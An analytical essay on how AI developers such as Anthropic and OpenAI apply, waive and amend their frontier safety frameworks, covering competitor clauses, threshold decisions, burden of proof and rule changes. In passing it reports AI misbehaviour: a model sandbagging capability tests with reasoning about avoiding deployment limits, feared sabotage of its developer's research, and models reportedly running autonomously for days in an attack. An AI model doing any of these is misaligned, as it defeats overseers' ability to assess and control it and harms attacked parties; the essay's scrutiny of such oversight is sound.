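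A common baseline would help only if the developers also counted the combined rise from all their models. If all five compared their models with the original 1% and each counted only its own 2 points, they would all still pass. If the combined rise had to stay within 3 points, the first model would pass, but the second would bring the rise to 4 points, so its developer would have to wait or improve its safeguards.

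This is hard on the second developer, whose model is no more dangerous than the first developer's, and it rewards whoever releases earliest. The five could instead split the 3 points equally, so that each would get 0.6 points and have to cut its model's risk by 70%. Either way, someone has to track the total risk across companies, using test results that rivals don't normally share. Real estimates would also be far rougher than these numbers, since developers often struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold at all.

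A fixed baseline also stops a rival's release from making a dangerous model look safe. For example, a model that adds 4 points of risk in a world without similar models would fail the 3-point test. If a rival then released a similar model without protection, the first model would add only 1 point and pass, although it hadn't changed. It would still fail if measured against the world before either release.

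Developers use fixed baselines to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used 2023. But competitor clauses let a developer consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection to require, and that baseline changes as rivals release new models. A model can cross the threshold because it is much more helpful than the tools of 2021 and still get weaker safeguards because a rival's model is just as helpful.

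The marginal-risk argument is also much weaker for dangers that come from the models themselves. If a model might sabotage the research of the company that built it, a second company with a similar model creates another chance of sabotage, and the first company's carelessness doesn't make that chance smaller. These risks add up much as they do in the table.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add little marginal risk. If it does so after deciding that the absolute risk from similar AI systems across the industry is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role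 in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

That approval is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's clause, which names no special approver. But Anthropic sets no limit on how much risk a model may add, and nobody keeps a running total of the added risk. All five developers in the example could follow these rules and still reach 11%, though they would at least have had to admit publicly that the risk was high.

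### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic turned its more ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the industry and dropped its implied promise to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a larger laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers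 to act, but the uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

The political climate had also moved towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety was slow. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed for future models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its highest security level, SL5, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

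Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching the higher thresholds.

Karnofsky puts less weight on politics. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he sees it mainly as fixing a design flaw. In his view, a rigid commitment is useful for making wrong choices harder later if its writers predicted the future well, but it makes right choices harder if they predicted badly. Staff may spend their time complying instead of reducing larger risks, or follow only the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable. Burdensome rules with small benefits can also turn people against safety work in general.

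Karnofsky's main example is protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that the company would reach capabilities requiring such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that it amounted to a pause. He didn't think Anthropic should do that while others continued. Planning for the next level of safeguards had therefore become a choice between plans that were unlikely to work and slow improvements that everyone hoped would be enough.

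Under the old policy, people at Anthropic had a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force a pause of several years. Williams and Freund treat this as a second justification for the change, alongside the problem of competition.

Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic much better at stopping users from getting around its protections, because the target was ambitious but achievable and many teams had to work towards it. His account is evidence that firm requirements can change what a company does, and a reason to keep them where the company can meet them.

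### When Anthropic would still delay

In Version 3.0's appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The last row of the table is an inference, since Anthropic lists only the first three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
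|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
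| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and its protections are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

Companies feel the most pressure to hurry in the last situation, which may well be the most common. Anthropic warns that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies.

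When Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, version 3.0 lets it continue, whereas version 2.2 favoured caution. In version 2.2, the full safeguards applied unless Anthropic had reason to think that a rival was behaving dangerously. In version 3.0, the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point, from strong protections that Anthropic might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

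The new policy is firmer in one respect. Under the old competitor clause, Anthropic could have loosened any required safeguard, including its ASL-3 protections. It now promises to maintain or improve those protections whatever its rivals do. If Heron's developer had made the same promise about its filter, it could not use a rival's unprotected model to justify relaxing the filter.

The competitor appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* may already matter in practice. Version 3.0 used the same test for a highly capable model as for the automated AI research threshold, and Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had crossed its threshold on AI-accelerated research. The appendix is still in version 3.4 (2026), the latest of several edits since February.

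### Criticisms and replies

Some people felt that Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. The layout of version 2.2 supports the critics on this point, because the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards was in the first sentence of the summary, while the competitor clause was in a footnote on page 13.

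Anthropic didn't use that footnote when it dropped the promise, either. In version 3.0 it said the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed the rule before its published condition for relaxing it had been met.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because they thought Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if Anthropic admitted in it that the risk was too high.

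Karnofsky doubts that a pause would work as a warning, because developers may spend a long time unable to show whether a model is safe or dangerous, and a company that paused during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. He agrees that pausing unilaterally could be the best option in some future situation, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

This is a good argument against an automatic pause of several years on ambiguous evidence, but a weaker one against a short pause. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026 shows that a leading developer can stop for days without waiting for its rivals, though not that it could stop for years and stay competitive. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time while outsiders examined the evidence.

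The argument that the safeguards are impossible has a similar gap. RAND's remark was about SL5, while the security standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky may be right that SL4 is also out of reach in the time available, but RAND's remark doesn't show that.

Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding new reports or goals. If competition is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Amodei's later proposal to let regulators block releases partly answers this argument. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that the company could make alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability.

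They nevertheless became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought a pause likely, and Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place. If Anthropic had kept the old promise, it would eventually have had to fall behind or invoke the competitor clause, which would have given it an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought being honest about this was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic has the same incentive under the new policy, since it can still use marginal risk to justify a release, but it now has to publish the argument and get it approved outside management.

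They also point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it kept. Version 2.2, by contrast, called for withdrawing a released model if its safeguards fell short and had no adequate substitute.

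## Deciding that the threshold was not reached

A developer doesn't need any of these clauses if it concludes that its model never reached the threshold, because the required safeguards then don't apply. It can reach this conclusion even after the model does well on a test for dangerous capabilities. Such a result only indicates that the model may have crossed the threshold, and someone still has to decide whether it did.

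OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a high test score alone doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold.

### How a test rules out a capability

Most tests are easier than the dangerous activity they represent. If a model can't find the mistake in a standard laboratory procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. A developer can therefore rule out the dangerous ability if the model fails the easier task.

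OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of a coding model released in February 2026. To reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the model would have to match a strong mid-career research engineer. OpenAI gave it 20 real problems, each of which had delayed a major company project by at least a day, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor. It did about as well as its predecessor at reproducing changes to OpenAI's own code. OpenAI concluded that it could rule out High.

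OpenAI uses three tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It regards strong results on all three as necessary for High capability but not sufficient, so passing the tests is much less informative than failing them. One reason strong results are not sufficient is that OpenAI's practice networks have no defenders who might notice an attack and stop it.

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model made a real attempt at the task. Some models refuse dangerous questions, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse and counts any remaining refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools may later improve the same model's performance.

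Models can also sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, its framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

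### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the result that triggers action and the level where danger begins. Developers need one because they test at intervals, and a model can improve between tests through more training or better tools.

Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in scale (roughly, the computing power used in training) away from the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. It had no way to confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold, so it relied on rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

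A developer can also adjust the margin by choosing a different trigger score. One of OpenAI's biology tests has three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures, and scientists who had used the procedures wrote the questions. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI set the trigger at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of their scores. Setting it at the median would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

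Tests can give conflicting evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert on virology problems. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway, as it had with earlier models in the GPT-5 family.

### When a test saturates

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. The developer can't use a saturated test to rule out that a model is dangerous, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

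A developer's new models can approach a threshold quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By then, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

The developer can build a harder test or run a trial with people, but both take time. It can instead ask experts or its own staff. They may notice problems that a test misses, such as that a model writes excellent code but loses track of a long project. But their judgement has no pass mark fixed in advance, and staff may stand to gain from the release.

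Developers can use their judgement to override even a test with a definite pass mark. Gallagher describes a case at xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it works as an agent, taking actions by itself.

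A developer may also decide that an earlier model's test results cover a new model. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations.

### Who has to prove what

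When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on what the developer does by default. It can apply the safeguards unless someone shows that the model is safe, or apply them only if someone shows that it is dangerous.

Suppose that before testing Heron, its developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is above the biology threshold. The test flags 90% of models above the threshold and 20% of models below it. It flags Heron.

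Imagine 1,000 models like Heron. Of the 300 above the threshold, the test flags 270. Of the 700 below it, the test flags 140. That makes 410 flagged models, of which 270 are above the threshold, so the chance that Heron is above it is now about 66%:

P(above, given a flag) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If "shown" means at least 90% sure, Heron has not been shown to be either dangerous or safe, because there is a 66% chance that it is above the threshold and a 34% chance that it is not.

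| Test result | Models | Chance of being above | Act unless shown safe | Act only if shown dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 410 | 66% | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Not flagged | 590 | 5% | No safeguards | No safeguards |

The two developers used the same test and agree about the odds, but their rules lead to different results. The developer that follows "act unless shown safe" puts safeguards on 140 models that don't need them and leaves them off 30 that do. The developer that follows "act only if shown dangerous" never puts safeguards on a safe model, but it releases all 300 dangerous ones without them.

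More testing may not settle the matter. Suppose the developer runs a second, independent test that is just as accurate. If it also flags Heron, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 89.7%, which is still slightly too low to show that it is. If it clears Heron, the chance falls to 19%, which is still too high to show that the model is safe.

A saturated test is worse. If it flags every model above the threshold and 95% of those below it, a flag raises the probability that a model is above the threshold only from 30% to 31%. The developer learns almost nothing from the flag, so the outcome depends on the developer's default rule.

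The right default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missing safeguard and a needless one were equally harmful, it would make sense to act whenever the chance that the threshold had been reached was above 50%. Waiting for 90% makes sense only if a needless safeguard does nine times as much harm as a missing one. That is hard to believe of a filter against weapons questions, but it could be true of a pause lasting several years. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before a long pause than before turning on a filter.

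### Claude Opus 4 gets safeguards as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards.

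Anthropic was also well prepared to apply the safeguards without delaying the model for long, because it had published its plans for ASL-3 classifiers, monitoring and security seven months earlier. Heron's team made the same recommendation, but the filter on Heron's programming interface wasn't ready, so the precaution required a much longer delay.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model with harmful aims of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

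Most of Anthropic's automated tests for this were saturated. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites one task from the system card for Opus 4.6, in which the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup. The task's threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

That doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, since a researcher also has to choose problems, notice strange results and recover from mistakes over weeks. But Anthropic could no longer use these tests to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had surveyed staff about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, alongside its automated tests.

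METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April 2026, examines the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 employees did not at first answer "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

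METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct its account. It had several other criticisms:

- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could push answers in one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.
- The survey told employees that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
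- People are often bad at judging how much AI helps their work, as METR had found in its own trials with software developers.
- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant anything below a 50% chance.

The last problem matters most for the burden of proof. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon do the job would have had to choose "unlikely", and Anthropic would have counted that as evidence that the model was below the threshold. If all 16 had thought so, the survey would have shown a unanimous "unlikely", even though a 40% chance is far from showing that a model is safe. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and this survey couldn't provide one by itself.

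Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI progress. METR thought this evidence added meaningful support, but still not enough.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied mostly on external evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. This suggests that Anthropic probably made the right decision, but much of that evidence did not exist at the time. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

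The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and might lead to the wrong decision for a more capable model.

The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to prefer finding that the model had not reached the threshold, though Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls under that pressure. In this case, the finding saved Anthropic less work than it might have, because its report on the model's sabotage risks included much of what the affirmative case it avoided would have. A wrong finding would therefore have mattered less in practice.

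### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI took the cautious approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, at least on cyberattacks. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber triggers. It completed 80% of the scenarios on the practice networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to rate High. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

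OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was above the High threshold. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out that the model was above the threshold, though it could have argued from Irregular's result that it was below. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI withheld full API access at launch and set up a separate programme for vetted security professionals.

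Within days of the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a dispute over another safeguard. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required protections against misalignment for a model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. The group alleged that this also broke a California law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

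OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said these protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework's table lists risks in one column and the safeguards they require in another. In the risk column, OpenAI says that a model with High cyber capability could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered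 these protections.

Another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have presented the model's limited autonomy in a report on those safeguards, where the Safety Advisory Group could examine it, rather than treating it as a reason to skip the report. The critics' reading therefore seems better, though the wording isn't as clear as some of them claimed.

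OpenAI didn't have these protections, which the framework may have required. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report for internal use.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. A US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the results on its practice networks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". But in Irregular's tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

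OpenAI therefore used opposite defaults for the same model. It applied safeguards for cyber capability because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. It also couldn't robustly show that the model was below the autonomy threshold, but it treated that ability as absent because the model hadn't demonstrated it. If it had used the cautious default both times, it would have needed the protections against misalignment even under its own reading of the framework.

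California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the suit was over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

That attack made it harder for OpenAI to reuse its earlier answer. Nolan (2026) wrote in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models involved had reportedly operated independently for days. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already treated as High for cyber capability. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

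Johnston and other experts also thought that the models might have reached the Critical threshold. But Johnston pointed out that a Critical model must be able to find exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been serious enough to show this. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the classification. On 10 August, the US congressman Casar asked OpenAI what level it had assigned the models, when, and who had made the decision. OpenAI still hadn't answered when he wrote again.

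## Amending the framework instead of granting an exception

A developer that can't show its model is below the threshold, and has no clause allowing an exception, can still change the rule. Unlike an exception, which excuses one model and leaves the rule as it was, an amendment changes the rule for that model and every later one.

Heron's developer, for example, could grant a sixty-day waiver for the faulty filter on its programming interface, or change its rule to cover only consumer products.

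| | Waiver | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Which models benefit | Heron | Heron and all later models |
| When it ends | After sixty days | When the company changes the rule again |
| What the company must justify | Releasing Heron with a filter that testers can beat | The new wording in general |
| What the record shows a year later | A signed departure from the rule | A model that complied |

The amendment may be easier to justify than the waiver, because the company can defend it without mentioning Heron, by arguing that business customers are more trustworthy than the public. The waiver requires the chief executive to explain why Heron can be released even though testers got past its filter within a day.

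Amendments have some advantages. Developers usually publish them, and Anthropic's board has had to approve them. If a rule is wrong, changing it is also better than waiving it for one model after another, because staff who see a rule waived every few months will stop taking it seriously.

### Who can change the rules

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed policy changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people decided whether to release a model, and they didn't need the board's consent to do so. They could therefore propose loosening a rule they were about to apply, but they couldn't change it without the board's approval.

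Anthropic also had to publish the new text before a change took effect and record the differences in a changelog. It set no minimum notice period and didn't rule out changes while a model was awaiting release, so it could have published a looser rule and used it the same day. The competitor clause was a footnote to this procedure, which suggests that Anthropic would have lowered its safeguards by amending the policy rather than by a separate executive decision.

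Anthropic still promises to log every change, both on its website and in the policy itself. Its log includes redlines, which mark every altered word, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite. A redline of a rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, and Anthropic explained its reasons separately, but readers had to find many of the dropped commitments by comparing the old and new versions themselves.

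OpenAI has called its framework a "living document" since the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, much as it does for a release. The chief executive can therefore both accept a model's residual risk and change the rule that limits it, although the board can reverse either decision. OpenAI also undertakes to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, as its processes and the regulations change.

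The Seoul commitments, which Google and Meta signed, allow companies to change their approach if they explain the changes publicly. Some laws now also require developers to publish changes.

### Changing a rule after missing it

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls in its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. After three of them, it changed the policy so that the same conduct would comply in future.

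After Anthropic finished one round of evaluations late, it lengthened the interval between rounds. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, though one reading of the old text required an amendment. The new policy no longer specified the tests in advance. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin, which Anthropic hadn't established in one domain.

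The fourth shortfall was that techniques for drawing out a model's full ability were missing. Anthropic promised to track such gaps, but it also replaced a rule about how much computing power to use for drawing out that ability with a general duty to match the efforts of a realistic attacker.

These amendments look more like corrections to the policy than changes made for Anthropic's convenience. Anthropic published its shortfalls alongside the changes, rather than only the new policy, so readers could see which rules it had missed and judge its reasons.

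An amendment can also turn one executive's interpretation into a permanent rule. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve accidentally ambiguous wording by following the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. OpenAI promised a similar clarification after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI writes its interpretation into the framework, a later model with High cyber capability but no long-range autonomy won't need the protections against misalignment that critics thought were mandatory.

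A clarification can also move a threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic described AI research as dangerously fast if two years of progress happened in one. Some readers weren't sure whether "progress" meant improvement in what AI systems can do or in researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant what AI systems can do. Because that progress also depends on computing power, doubling researchers' productivity might speed it up by much less than double. The clarified threshold is therefore probably harder to reach than one based on productivity.

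### Anthropic's insider rule

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights from theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Before version 2.2, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard no longer covered the employees who could most easily steal the weights, though it still covered employees without such access.

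Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard was meant to address didn't call for this protection. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards in general) than from theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

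The argument about sabotage is convincing. The one about weapons is weaker, because an employee who stole the weights and put them online would give everyone an unguarded model. Jailbreaks may also be more likely than theft by criminal hackers, yet Anthropic kept the protection against those hackers. Its case therefore depends on few employees being able to steal the weights, and on those employees being unlikely to try. That may be right, but Anthropic gave no figures.

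A sceptic would point out that version 2.1 had been in force for only six weeks, and that Anthropic had already relaxed another part of the policy in that version. It dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That commitment would have come due with its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into neat levels.

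The best evidence would be a security assessment from before 14 May. If Anthropic already met the wider standard, the amendment made no difference to Opus 4. If it fell short only in protecting against insiders with access to the weights, the amendment spared it from having to delay the model or find interim measures that gave equal protection. Dated drafts of the amendment would also help, since a proposal from the previous autumn would look better than one from the week before.

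Some evidence supports Anthropic. Its non-binding plans of October 2024 included removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and requiring more than one person to authorise access. If it had done both by May, it may have lowered its formal obligation without greatly reducing its actual protection.

### The threshold for novel weapons

A year later, on 26 May 2026, Anthropic published version 3.3 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic didn't specify in the log entry whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach, so readers have to work this out from the redline.

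A developer can adjust several parts of a threshold like this. In version 2.2, for example, Anthropic's higher weapons threshold described a model that could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Assuming a stronger team or a less impressive programme makes the threshold easier to reach, because the model needs to contribute less. Either change could be a sensible correction, since the first description of such a danger is largely guesswork.

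A developer may word the new threshold so that its next model passes. To address this concern, it could assess that model against both the old and new versions and publish both results. If the model is below both thresholds, the change didn't affect its release. If it is above only the old one, the developer has to explain why that threshold was wrong for this particular model, much as it would for a waiver.

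Anthropic had strengthened one outside check a month earlier, in version 3.2, by authorising the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust could ask a reviewer to compare the two thresholds.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI made much larger changes on 15 April 2025. It replaced its four-step scale with two thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It also moved some other risks, including long-range autonomy, into research categories, which have no thresholds that trigger safeguards.

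In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for minimizing them, and clearer guidance for its staff. A risk now counted only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported both support and criticism, including from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who thought the company had reduced its commitments. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. These measures can catch customers who break the rules, but they don't require OpenAI to withhold a model that is too persuasive.

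In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the requirement that a danger meet all five criteria at once. Persuasion shows why this matters. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That would be severe, but it is hard to measure and the damage might build up slowly, so OpenAI could exclude persuasion without deciding that it was harmless.

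OpenAI also changed its rule on releases. According to Goldman and Kahn, the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps. The change was smaller than this description suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk after safeguards, while High now describes what the model can do before them. A High model with excellent safeguards might have passed under both rules. But the old rule at least required a score, whereas the test is now whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

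Some of the changes were improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for connecting tests to safeguards more clearly and for addressing misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally. It also criticized OpenAI for not specifying how confident it had to be in most of its safeguards, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment". Because OpenAI made all these changes at once, it could accurately call the new version an improvement overall even though parts of it were looser.

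OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day and assessed them under the new version of the framework. To judge whether dropping persuasion made these models easier to release, outsiders would need to know how they scored on the old persuasion scale. A low score would mean that the change removed no obstacle.

### The rewrite that began with Astra

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI gave two reasons: models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and most of the text dated from 2023. Age can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had substantially revised the text only sixteen months earlier. A better reason is that the framework focuses on releases, while the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. OpenAI said it needed an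 approach covering training as well as deployment.

There was no sign of the new version by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November. They include a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's 18 November account of its risk management doesn't mention one either.

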